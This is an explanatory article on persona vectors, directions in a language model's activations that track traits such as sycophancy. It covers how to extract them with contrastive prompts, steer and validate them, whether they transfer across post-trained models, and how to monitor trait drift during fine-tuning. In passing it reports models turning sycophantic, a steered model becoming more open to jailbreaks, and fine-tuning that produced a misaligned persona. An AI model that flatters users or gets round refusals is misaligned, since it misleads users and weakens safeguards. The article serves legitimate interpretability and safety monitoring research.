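# Persona vectors from contrastive prompts, and whether they carry over between differently post-trained models

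## What persona vectors are and why post-training matters to them

A persona vector is a direction in a language model's internal activations that tracks a behavioural trait, such as sycophancy, malice or a tendency to invent facts. To compute one, researchers have the model answer the same questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to avoid it, then subtract the average activations in the second case from those in the first. The vector helps them estimate how strongly the model is about to show the trait, strengthen or weaken the trait as the model writes, and keep it from growing during further training. Chen and colleagues introduced the method under this name in 2025, working with instruction-tuned chat models.

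A developer might extract a sycophancy vector from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model whose weights Alibaba publishes, and find that subtracting it makes the model less likely to praise a bad plan. Adding the vector during fine-tuning might also seem to keep the finished model from flattering users, with few side effects. If the developer's company also runs a much larger assistant, whose makers trained it at length towards a written description of its personality and values, the developer would want to know whether the method, or at least the finding, can be trusted there. That depends on what the vector is inside a model, and on how training has changed the model by the time anyone measures it.

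### A trait as a direction

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers called activations, several thousand of them in a model with seven or eight billion parameters. The list passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. The layer adds its output to the list instead of replacing it. The running sum is called the residual stream, and after the last layer the model uses it to predict the next token.

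The residual stream at one layer is a list of *d* numbers, **h**, which is a point in *d*-dimensional space. A persona vector, **v**, is a list of the same length that gives a direction in that space. The projection, **h**·**v** / ‖**v**‖, measures how far the activation lies along that direction. Steering replaces **h** with **h** + α**v**, where the size of α sets the strength and its sign determines whether the trait grows or shrinks. For example, in two dimensions, if **h** = (3, 4) and **v** = (1, 0), the projection is 3, and steering with α = 2 moves the activation to (5, 4). Steering while the model generates does not change its weights.

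It is not obvious that a trait as loosely defined as sycophancy corresponds to a single vector, so the claim has to be tested empirically. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the idea to Word2vec, an early system for representing words as vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". For traits, the more persuasive evidence is causal, because adding the vector changes the model's behaviour. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) gives an example with a sycophancy vector at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B. Asked about eating nothing but dessert, the model calls it a great idea when the vector is added with a multiplier of 2, and declines to recommend the diet when the multiplier is −2. This single pair of replies illustrates the effect but does not measure it.

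Traits are also only part of what the residual stream carries. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for hundreds of characters from three chat models and looked for the main directions along which the characters differ. Those directions explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance in activations on ordinary chat responses, and the researchers suppose the rest relates to the content and syntax of the response. The difference between two sets of responses can therefore easily include something besides the trait, such as a recurring word. Averaging over many responses is meant to remove these unrelated differences.

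The method builds on several papers from 2023. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) computed a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, such as one about love and one about hate. Two months later, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named the wider field in *Representation Engineering*. They studied representations rather than single neurons or circuits, and distinguished reading a concept from controlling it. By using this kind of control to make a model more honest, they raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points. Contrastive activation addition then averaged the difference in activations over many pairs of multiple-choice answers. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) still uses this technique, but ends both members of each pair with the same answer token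 so that the vector captures the behaviour rather than the token. According to Lambert's restatement of their work, Chen and colleagues automated the process. A strong language model writes contrasting system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation) from a trait's name and a short description, and the model under study generates the responses.

Post-training matters at this last step because the vector comes from the model's own responses to instructions to flatter or to speak plainly, and those responses depend on its training.

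### From pretrained model to assistant

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token of a large body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting base model may well continue "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant, and the sequence of stages they use is the post-training recipe. Recipes vary a good deal, but the stages usually come in the order below.

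In **supervised fine-tuning (SFT)**, developers collect conversations with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers token by token. They use the same loss function as in pretraining but normally exclude the user's words from it. Lambert illustrates with Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe that uses about a million examples at this stage.

**Preference optimisation** trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, without the separate reward model that earlier methods needed. Because DPO compares whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid, it strongly affects tone and manner.

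**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).** The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The reward depends on correctness, not personality, but training could still change the model's personality.

**Character training** is meant to give a model particular traits, values and ways of speaking, which developers often write down in a constitution or model specification. It reuses the tools of the earlier stages on different data, so it differs from them more in goal than in algorithm. Anthropic added it to the training of its Claude 3 models. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, has described a process in which the model writes queries relevant to a trait, answers them, and ranks its answers by how well they fit the trait.

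Much of the open research on character training, including *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), uses LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the model's original weights stay frozen.

Any of these stages can affect a persona vector in several ways. For example, training an assistant hard against flattery may leave the direction for sycophancy intact but move the assistant's ordinary responses lower along it. An old vector then still works, but the baseline has shifted. The training may instead change how the model represents flattery, so that the old vector points in a slightly wrong direction. It may also change the typical size of the activations, so that a steering coefficient that used to have a mild effect now has an extreme one, or none.

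There is a reasonable argument that the directions survive post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) considers the hypothesis that pretraining produces a model able to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects one of them. If this is right, the traits have directions before any assistant exists. Lu and colleagues reach the compatible view that post-training moves a model towards one region of the space of personas but ties it there only loosely. However, both groups studied open models with no known history of long character training, and the developer needs to find out how loosely a heavily character-trained assistant is tied to its persona.

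### How light is "lightly tuned"?

Taken literally, the term "lightly tuned" is inaccurate for models such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, even when it is used to contrast them with the character-trained assistants of the large laboratories.

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes training the model for two epochs on more than a million SFT examples, then applying DPO with about 150,000 preference pairs, chiefly on mathematics, coding, logic and instruction following. Reinforcement learning against a reward model followed, with eight responses sampled for each query. People and automated systems labelled the reward model's training data according to truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and freedom from bias.

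*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes six rounds of post-training, each using SFT, DPO and newly collected preference data. The SFT data included over 2.7 million model-generated code examples. Unless otherwise noted, the paper describes the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters, so the exact quantities for the 8B model are less certain.

Some of this work concerned the models' manner. Meta's team filtered out excess emojis and exclamation marks, and reduced the number of responses with phrases like "I'm sorry" because the model had become too apologetic. The Qwen team wanted helpful answers to be positive and engaging. But neither account describes a written character that the model should have in every conversation. Meta said it wanted nearly the opposite, a generic model whose tone and persona a developer could set through the system prompt. It had annotators write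 such prompts and check whether the model kept to them over a conversation.

Post-training matters for persona vectors because extracting them depends on the model following a system prompt to take on a trait. Meta trained Llama 3 to follow such prompts. An assistant with a firmly trained character may follow them less readily. This is an inference from the two training goals and needs testing.

Ordinary chat models also have default traits, and these differ between models. Lu and colleagues compared the default behaviour of their three models with vectors for 240 traits. Qwen 3 32B was closest to traits such as pensive and educational, Llama 3.3 70B to strategic, patient and diplomatic, and Google's Gemma 2 27B to calm and methodical. Maiya and colleagues measured which traits a model prefers to express when it has a choice. They compared the instruct releases of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B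 and Gemma 3 4B before giving them any character training. The preference rankings agreed only moderately, with an average rank correlation of 0.44 (a value of 1 would mean identical rankings). A result that holds on both Qwen and Llama therefore already holds across a modest difference in default traits.

"Light" is fair in one sense. Lambert speaks of lighter recipes relative to frontier models, whose developers now use far more computing power for reinforcement learning. But the contrast that matters to the developer is in what the training was for, not how much there was. The ordinary Qwen and Llama chat models had substantial post-training for usefulness, accuracy and safety. They are not known to have had long training towards a written character, though a technical report can leave things out.

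Even less is known about the other side of the comparison. Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents that describe how their models should behave, but Maiya and colleagues note that the companies do not disclose the full details of the training. Lambert adds that outsiders cannot tell how much effort a developer puts into making a model follow its document. So if a vector behaves differently on such an assistant, the cause could be character training, but it could also be size, pretraining data or the amount of reinforcement learning.

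### Three questions about carrying over

"Carry over" can mean at least three things, and a vector or finding that carries over in one sense may not in the others. The source model is the one the vector or finding came from, and the target model is the one on which the developer wants to rely on it.

To find out whether the extraction method works on the target, the developer repeats the whole procedure on it and checks that the new vector does what it should. Results from Lu and colleagues are somewhat encouraging, since they used methods similar to those of Chen and colleagues to obtain vectors from models by three different companies, the largest with 70 billion parameters. But they had to discard responses in which the model failed to take on the character, and they dropped characters with fewer than ten usable responses. If an assistant refuses to flatter, or flatters only feebly, the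 same filter could leave too few responses to average.

The developer can also test whether the old vector works unchanged on the target model. For this to work, the two models must at least have residual streams of the same width, and each position in the vector must mean the same thing in both. This may hold when both models descend from the same pretrained model, but there is no reason to expect it between a Qwen and a Llama model, even if they organise personas alike. Lu and colleagues found that the main axis of variation ordered the characters almost identically in all three of their models, with correlations above 0.92, but a shared ordering does not make the vectors interchangeable. Moskvoretskii and colleagues test each vector on the checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training) that produced it, and separately on later, post-trained versions of the same model.

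The developer found that adding the sycophancy vector during fine-tuning prevents flattery and has few side effects. That result comes from one model, one set of training data and one coefficient, so it might not hold on the target even if a freshly extracted vector steers the target perfectly well. For example, one of the personas that Maiya and colleagues trained, which they call "loving", validates the user's feelings and offers kind support. In an assistant like that, the direction for sycophancy might overlap with warmth that its makers intended, and an intervention against sycophancy could damage that warmth. The developer would not have seen this problem in the source model, which has no such character.

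The three questions also differ in how much work they take to answer. All of them require access to the target model's activations, so only the owner of a closed model can answer them for that model. Extracting a new vector then takes little work. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 20 prompts with five phrasings of the instruction, or 100 responses for each persona. A developer who can do this has little need for the old vector in steering. Reusing it makes sense mainly as a fixed measure, for example to track one trait through successive stages of training. The finding about prevention takes the most work to check, because it requires new fine-tuning runs on the target, with and without the vector, and a measurement of whatever else changed.

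## Extracting a persona vector and checking that it works

Extraction begins with a short description of a trait, such as Lambert's for sycophancy, "excessive agreeableness and flattery". A language model uses this description to write contrasting instructions, a set of questions, and a rubric for scoring how strongly a response shows the trait. A judge model applies the rubric, and the developer averages the activations behind the passing responses for each side of the contrast, then subtracts one average from the other. This always produces some vector, even if the model answering the questions ignored its instructions, so the developer has to test the vector before relying on it.

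### From a description to two sets of responses

For sycophancy, one instruction in a pair might tell the model to agree with users and praise their ideas, and the other to give a candid opinion even if it disappoints. Using several phrasings of each keeps the vector from depending on the wording of a single prompt. *Persona Matters* (2026), which steers models that write and grade short answers, uses five phrasings on each side and 20 questions. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, use the same numbers and ask every question under every phrasing, which gives 100 responses on each side. *Neural Transparency* (2025) uses a larger set, with 400 responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct under five pairs of instructions, and Lu and colleagues generated 2,400 responses on each side for every trait.

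The questions must give the model an opportunity to show the trait. For example, a request for an opinion on a user's business plan gives it much more opportunity to flatter than a question about the boiling point of water. Stylistic traits can appear in almost any response. For these, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, had a model write questions on varied everyday subjects, such as what makes a good cup of coffee, so that the vector would not encode a particular topic.

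The model that writes the instructions may not need to be especially capable. *PERSONA* (2026) varied this model and applied the resulting vectors to Llama-3-8B. When a Qwen2.5 model of about one billion parameters wrote the instructions, the steered model scored 8.93 on a personality benchmark, compared with 8.39 for simple prompting. This result concerns broad personality traits on a single target model, so it might not hold for a trait that is harder to describe.

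Once the model under study has answered the questions, a judge model, often GPT-4.1-mini, scores each response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it expresses the trait. Bas and Novak use GPT-4.1 and average the judge's likely scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using only the score it writes. If the judge gives 80 a probability of 0.6 and 70 a probability of 0.4, the score is 76. They treat the score as missing if the judge refuses or puts less than a quarter of its probability on numbers.

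The usual filter keeps responses to the positive instruction that score above 50 for the trait and responses to the negative instruction that score below 50. *Persona Matters* and Moskvoretskii and colleagues also require a coherence score of about 50 or more, since a garbled response could add its own activation pattern to the average. Lu and colleagues instead kept a trait only if at least ten pairs differed by 50 points or more.

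### From responses to a vector

For each remaining response, the researcher records the residual stream at one layer for every token and averages over the response's tokens to get one list of numbers, **a**. *Persona Matters* also computed versions from the average over the prompt's tokens and from the last prompt token alone, but used the response average in its reported experiments. Averaging over the response suits a trait such as flattery, which may be spread over several sentences. Some of the instruction's influence remains, because the model can still attend to the instruction as it writes. The vector may therefore contain some trace of the instruction to flatter, along with flattery itself.

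The persona vector is the difference between the two means:

**v** = (1/|S⁺|) Σ **a**ᵢ − (1/|S⁻|) Σ **a**ⱼ

Here S⁺ is the set of responses that show the trait, S⁻ is the set that do not, and the sums run over *i* in S⁺ and *j* in S⁻. Suppose a model's residual stream had only three numbers. If the positive responses average (3, 1, 2) and the negative ones (1, 1, 0.5), the vector is (2, 0, 1.5). The second number is 0 because both sets have the same average there. Ideally, anything that comes from the questions and not the trait cancels in this way. The vector's length is √(2² + 0² + 1.5²) = 2.5, so the unit vector is (0.8, 0, 0.6). The projections of the positive and negative means onto it are 3.6 and 1.1, and the gap between them equals the length of the original vector.

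The example also shows why filtering matters. Suppose a fifth of the responses in the positive set were actually candid, with activations that average (1, 1, 0.5). The positive mean would fall to (2.6, 1, 1.7) and the vector to (1.6, 0, 1.2), which has the same direction but is 20% shorter. In practice, the failures probably won't all resemble candid responses. If the model refuses to answer some questions, the positive mean moves towards the activations for refusals, and the vector's direction changes too.

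Steering then replaces **h** with **h** + α**v** at the chosen layer, for each token the model generates. With **h** = (1, 2, 1) and α = 1, the activation becomes (3, 2, 2.5) and its projection rises from 1.4 to 3.9. Steering with the unit vector would need a coefficient of 2.5 for the same effect, so a coefficient is hard to interpret without the length of the vector it multiplies. In one experiment, Subbiah and colleagues averaged unit vectors and set the coefficient to about twice the typical length of the original vectors at that layer. At layer 20, the coefficient was 58 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 8 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Using the Qwen coefficient on Llama would steer it about seven times as strongly as their rule prescribes.

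### Choosing a layer and a strength

Extraction gives one candidate vector per layer, because each layer has its own difference of means. Lambert describes the usual rule, which is to steer with each candidate and keep the layer where steering has the strongest effect. To save work, many researchers use a single layer instead. Bas and Novak steer only at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, and *Persona Matters* uses one layer for all traits. This makes traits simpler to compare, but a trait may appear hard to steer only because its best layer is a different one, as Bas and Novak acknowledge about their own results.

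Subbiah and colleagues describe their search in enough detail to copy. They tried layers 16 and 20, with whole-number coefficients from 1 to 5 at each, and scored responses to five random questions. Among the settings with an average coherence of at least 75, they kept the one with the highest trait score, then searched around its coefficient in steps of 0.1. Without the coherence minimum, the search could select a setting that makes the model repeat flattering phrases instead of answering.

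This search used questions from the same set that produced the vectors, so its scores are a best case, as the researchers say. With only five questions, chance could also have affected the scores considerably. A developer with more computing time could tune on one set of questions and report results on another.

### Testing the vector

The basic test is whether the trait becomes stronger as the coefficient rises, on questions not used in extraction and without any instruction to show the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use a separate set of 20 neutral prompts and sample ten responses to each. Repeated sampling matters because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a single reply that shows the trait may be chance. In the best cases, the relationship between the coefficient and the measured score is nearly linear. Lambert reports that a straight line explained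 more than 94% of the variance for nine of the ten personality vectors in *PERSONA*.

A large push in almost any direction may change how a model writes, so a rising score alone does not show that the direction is special. The developer can check this by comparing it with control vectors of the same length, such as a random direction. For a stricter control, the developer shuffles the positive and negative labels across all the responses and computes the difference of means again. This shuffled vector comes from real activations, so it reflects the ways responses commonly vary, but any link to the trait is accidental. It will usually be very short, because the two shuffled means nearly coincide, so the developer must scale it up to the length of the real vector. Repeating the shuffle many times shows how large an effect arises by chance.

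Most of these tests rely on a judge, so the judge needs testing too. According to Subbiah and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found good agreement between their judge and people for malice, sycophancy and hallucination. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), three people checked both trait and coherence scores, using ten pairs of responses per persona for each. But every trait pair compared a response that scored above 80 with one that scored between 10 and 30. A judge could pass that test and still be unreliable around 50, the usual filter cutoff.

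*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) has a more demanding check. The researchers used the judge only to sort responses into three groups, and discarded those with scores between 30 and 70. They then showed four annotators 100 responses, including some that the judge had found unclear or had scored at the opposite end of the scale from the instruction. The annotators knew neither the instruction nor the judge's score. They saw a clear tendency one way or the other in 79% of the responses. This confirms that the model was showing traits people can recognise, though about a fifth of the responses were unclear to them.

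Adding a second judge from another developer is an easy further check. It helps with a bias that Bas and Novak mention, where a judge may give caricatures higher scores because an exaggerated trait is easier to detect. Some traits can be measured without scoring style at all. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) also records the steered model's choices, such as how much money it shares in the Dictator Game, where one player decides how to split a sum with another. If a generosity vector makes the model sound generous but doesn't change the amount it shares, the vector has mostly changed the model's tone.

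The same paper measures projections onto the vector. These projections do not independently confirm that steering works, because adding α**v** at a layer raises the projection there by α‖**v**‖, whatever the model then writes.

The last check is for side effects. Trait vectors are rarely at right angles to one another, so steering along one usually moves the model along others. If warmth had the unit vector (0, 0, 1) in the three-number example, adding the sycophancy vector once would raise the projection onto warmth by 1.5. The overlap between vectors can help identify which other traits to score, but the effect on behaviour depends on the later layers.

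Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, propose checking for side effects at three levels: whether steering preserves general abilities such as fluency and arithmetic, whether it preserves behaviour closely related to the target, and whether that related behaviour survives when the inputs change. They tested steering that stops a model from refusing harmless requests. The steered models mostly kept their general abilities and still refused most openly harmful requests. But they became clearly more vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request), even when the researchers had built the vector to preserve proper refusals. For sycophancy, the equivalent would be to check that a model steered away from flattery still agrees with users who are right, in long or emotional conversations as well as in short test questions.

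### How reliably vectors steer

Papers that introduce a steering method usually demonstrate it on a few traits, but Bas and Novak tried 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, including double spacing, talking like a pirate, neuroticism, sycophancy and impersonating Marie Curie. They varied the steering coefficient from 1 to 20 and scored the responses for trait expression, coherence and relevance to the question.

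As the coefficient increased, the trait score usually rose, peaked at a low or moderate value, and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. The trait score may fall because a model pushed far enough stops producing sentences in which a judge could find any trait. This rise and fall is consistent with the straight lines in *PERSONA*, which may cover only the rising part of the curve. Because the score can fall after it peaks, a weak effect at one coefficient could mean that the coefficient is either too low or too high.

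Bas and Novak also compared steering with simply telling the same model to adopt the behaviour. The average trait scores were:

| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours, such as sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They conclude that steering works for dispositions and fails for behaviour that needs specific knowledge, since a vector may change how a model speaks without supplying facts about Marie Curie's life. This would favour persona vectors, which usually target dispositions. The ranking is not very secure, though, because in the same paper's test of different coefficients, archetypes reached some of the highest peak scores, while personality traits and misalignment behaviours peaked lower and declined sooner. They do not reconcile the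 two results.

Steering produced much lower-quality responses than prompting. Averaged over all trials, coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, and relevance was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. Much of this gap may be due to excessive coefficients, so these averages probably overstate how much quality drops with a well-chosen coefficient.

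For a "vegan" persona, vectors built from few examples worked best at low steering coefficients, while those built from more examples could be used at higher ones. Bas and Novak suggest that about ten examples are enough to find a direction, and that a hundred or more reduce the noise in it.

A vector can also pass every test on short questions and then fail in real use. Subbiah and colleagues extracted vectors for 36 writing-style preferences from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tuned each as described above. Even in this favourable setting, some vectors had almost no effect or made the output incoherent. Bullet points and a formal tone worked well on both models, while rhyme and screenplay format did badly on both. Other results depended on the model, with the emoji vector working very well on Qwen and the onomatopoeia vector on Llama.

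The researchers then used the vectors in 125 summarising tasks and 100 email-writing tasks. Many vectors lost much of their effect, more often in summaries than in emails. Those for second-person narration and headed sections carried over poorly on both models, but the one for writing like a tweet became more effective. The researchers suggest that a distinctive style is unnatural in summaries because summarising is an impersonal task. Part of the change could also come from measurement, because different judges scored the short questions and the writing tasks, using different scales. Still, the models and vectors were the same throughout, so a vector can lose its effect on a new task even when the model hasn't changed.

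When Subbiah and colleagues applied two vectors at once, the average trait score fell by 16 to 40 points, depending on how they combined them. With four, most methods produced little or no sign of the requested styles. A developer who wants an assistant to be less sycophantic, less likely to make things up and more concise therefore cannot assume that three vectors that work separately will also work in combination.

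Bas and Novak found that the separation between positive and negative responses did not predict how well a trait could be steered. Across their 50 behaviours, the correlation between separation and the trait score under steering was −0.045. Their paper describes the separation as a difference in activations in one place and as a difference in trait scores in another, so it is unclear which measure they used.

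Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, got a very different result by accounting for the spread within each set. Their signal-to-noise ratio is ‖**v**‖² divided by the sum of the total variances of the positive and negative activations. In the three-number example, ‖**v**‖² is 6.25. If each set has a total variance of 1.25, the ratio is 2.5 and the two sets hardly overlap along the vector. If each has a total variance of 12.5, the ratio for the same vector is only 0.25.

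Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, and the correlation was still 0.74 when Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for either the dataset or the layer. They also built artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of a behaviour. In these, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how close the difference of means came to that direction. This suggests that a low ratio is a sign of a badly estimated vector.

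Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion from 36 datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable when the positive and negative activations were well separated along the vector and when the differences between individual positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions.

The ratio is probably worth computing, since it needs only activations the developer already has. But both studies steered models on questions with fixed answer options. Bhattarai and Alhanai defined steerability as how fast the model's preference for the desired option grows with the coefficient, whereas Bas and Novak had a judge score free text. A vector can change the choice between two options and still make a paragraph worse. Nobody has yet shown that the ratio predicts success in open conversation, so it cannot replace a steering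 test.

### What a failed extraction shows

A model may still represent sycophancy as a direction even if the developer extracts a sycophancy vector, tries several layers and coefficients, and finds no usable effect. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, give strong evidence against concluding from such a failure that the direction is absent. They trained the directions instead of extracting them. Their "shift adapter" adds one vector per layer to the residual stream for every input, while the model's own weights stay frozen. Training adjusts the vectors until the model reproduces examples of the desired behaviour.

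On 18 language models, they compared this with three kinds of extracted vector: the difference of means, the main direction of variation among the differences, and a vector taken from a prompt containing worked examples. The nine behaviours were four traits in a broad sense (answering in a given language, persona or format), three transformations (such as returning the last word of the input), and two arbitrary mappings (such as a letter cipher). The researchers chose the strength of each extracted vector using 200 instructions and tested every method on 800 others.

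On average, the trained shift reached an adherence of 0.68, where 1 would be perfect, and the best extracted vector reached 0.17. For the four traits alone, the figures were 0.45 and 0.20. The gap for the traits is more relevant here, because a difference of means is unlikely to teach a model a cipher. Researchers don't usually build persona vectors for these traits, and the comparison did not use the full pipeline with its judge and filter, so a carefully made sycophancy vector might score higher than 0.20.

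In these models, adding a fixed vector could produce the behaviour, but the usual extraction methods often missed that vector. A failed extraction therefore shows only that one procedure failed with one set of prompts, not that the model lacks a usable direction. This holds whatever the exact size of the gap. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) provides further support, as it used a vector from a related fine-tuned model to recover directions that the standard procedure could not extract.

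Training a shift means optimising it on examples of the desired behaviour, and any shift that produces the behaviour will do. Success therefore shows that the model can exhibit the trait when steered, but not that it uses the same direction when it flatters a user without steering.

Gröger and colleagues also measured how precise a direction has to be. They rotated trained shifts away from their original direction and found that at least 90% of the gain remained after rotations of up to 34 degrees, and half remained after rotations of up to 50 degrees. When they rotated one trait's shift towards another trait's, the limits fell to 13 and 26 degrees. A fairly wide range of directions therefore produces a given behaviour, and small errors in extraction should do little harm unless they lean towards another trait.

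### Different vectors, same behaviour

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering vectors are non-identifiable in the statistical sense, meaning that different vectors would produce the same observed behaviour. If so, a steering test cannot determine which of them the model itself uses.

Their argument starts with the layers after the point of steering, which turn the activation **h** into logits, the scores for each possible next token. A small push α**v** changes the logits by approximately αJ**v**, where J is a matrix that records how much each logit changes when each number in **h** changes. If J**n** = 0 for some direction **n**, then J(**v** + c**n**) = J**v** for any number c. To this approximation, adding any multiple of **n** to **v** therefore doesn't change how it steers the model.

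In the three-number example, suppose the later layers ignore the second number. Then (2, 0, 1.5) and (2, 5, 1.5) have the same effect on the output, but their cosine similarity is only 0.45. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, so someone who compared only the vectors might conclude that they represent rather different things.

This argument works only if the later layers ignore the same direction for every prompt, and J changes from prompt to prompt. The approximation also fails for large coefficients. Venkatesh and Kurapath tried to show that real models have many such directions by measuring how many dimensions the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct occupy. For Llama, they found between 57 and 63 out of 4,096. However, the later layers do not necessarily ignore a direction in which activations rarely vary,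 and the researchers say they have not verified the connection.

Their behavioural tests are more informative. For five traits, such as formality and agreeableness, they added a random orthogonal vector to each steering vector, then compared the outputs steered by the original and altered vectors on 100 new prompts. Averaged over ten random vectors and the five traits, the difference in trait scores was about 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below 0.2, the common threshold for a negligible difference. In another test on different kinds of prompts, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness in some conditions, which the paper attributes to noisy classifiers.

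With the formality vector on Qwen, steering moved the logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding a vector of matched length at right angles to it moved them by another 40.9. The added vector clearly changed the model's output, even though the classifiers measured little difference in the trait. The evidence therefore shows only that many different vectors can have about the same effect on one trait while differing in their other effects, which is a weaker claim than the mathematical one. This is a further reason to check for side effects before choosing between two vectors that steer equally well.

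Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared the difference of means with the main direction of variation in the activations. The two vectors had cosine similarities from −0.54 to 0.32, but their trait scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. The scores would also be close if neither vector had much effect, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that the two methods work equally well. Braun's result is easier to interpret. He built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt and found that they pointed in distinct directions but steered about equally well, and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets.

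Two extractions from the same model can produce vectors with low cosine similarity, so an equally low similarity between vectors from two models or two stages of training does not show that a trait has moved or disappeared. Repeating the extraction on one model with different prompts gives a baseline for how much similarity to expect when nothing has changed.

It also means that a vector can be good for steering but poor for reading. The vectors (2, 0, 1.5) and (2, 5, 1.5) steer the imaginary model identically. The activations (1, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 1) differ only in the second number, which the later layers ignore. Both have a projection of 1.4 onto the first vector. Their projections onto the second vector are 0.6 and 2.4, so a developer who relied on it would report a large rise in sycophancy even though the model's behaviour had not changed.

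## Monitoring trait shifts during fine-tuning

A developer who fine-tunes a chat model on customer-service transcripts may want to know, before training ends, whether the model is becoming more sycophantic. The developer can run a fixed set of prompts through the model at each checkpoint and measure how far its average activation has moved along a persona vector for sycophancy. This takes little compute because it needs neither generated responses nor a judge. Lu and colleagues track drift in a similar way within a conversation, where the model's weights don't change.

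### Measuring the shift

The developer starts with a set of neutral prompts, which neither ask for the trait nor come from the training data. The original model processes them, and the developer averages the residual stream at one layer over all the prompts. After some fine-tuning, the new checkpoint processes exactly the same prompts. Subtracting the first average from the second gives the change in activation, **Δ**. Two numbers relate this change to the persona vector. One is the projection, computed as before but with **Δ** in place of the activation **h**. The other is the cosine similarity:

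cosine = **Δ**·**v** / (‖**Δ**‖ ‖**v**‖)

The three-number sycophancy vector used earlier, (2, 0, 1.5), has a length of 2.5. If fine-tuning changes the average activation by (1, 2, 0.5), the projection of that change onto the vector is (2 + 0 + 0.75) / 2.5 = 1.1. The change has a length of about 2.29, so the cosine is 1.1 / 2.29 = 0.48. The largest part of the change is the 2 in the second position, where the sycophancy vector has a 0, which means that much of the change is perpendicular to the vector.

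The projection gives the size of the shift towards the trait, but interpreting that size requires a scale. In the example, the averages for flattering and candid responses were 2.5 apart along the vector, so a shift of 1.1 covers 44% of that distance. The scale differs between models: Subbiah and colleagues' vectors were about seven times as long on Qwen as on Llama, so a shift that covered the whole distance on Llama would cover only about a seventh of the distance on Qwen.

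The cosine measures how closely the change aligns with the trait direction, regardless of the change's size. A change of (0.08, 0, 0.06) has a cosine of 1, but its projection is only 0.1 and it would probably not affect behaviour. A small cosine can still matter in a real model, because two random directions in 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about ±0.016.

An experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, shows why it helps to report both the projection and the cosine. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on code with security flaws and projected the change in activations onto a vector for misaligned behaviour. The projection was +15.1 with a very small LoRA adapter and −16.1 with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. Full fine-tuning changed the activations 1.75 times as much overall, so although the projections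 were similar in size, its cosine was only −0.10, compared with +0.17 for the adapter.

### Which tokens, which layer, whose vector

Prompt tokens are the simplest place to measure because both checkpoints process identical text. According to Lambert, Chen and colleagues used the last prompt token to predict how strongly the coming response would show a trait. Response tokens are closer to the behaviour, but the two checkpoints write different responses, so the difference between their averages reflects changes in both the model and the text. Running both checkpoints on the same saved responses avoids this problem. Measuring on fixed text also helped Drake and Eberstadt, whose fine-tuned models often answered ordinary questions in code, leaving few prose answers to judge.

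The usual layer to monitor is the one the vector came from, which works as long as training can affect activations there. On fixed text, the residual stream at a layer depends only on the weights up to that layer. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues trained only the last three layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on unsafe medical advice, and the model still learned to give such advice. A monitor at a middle layer of that model would have shown exactly zero change on fixed text.

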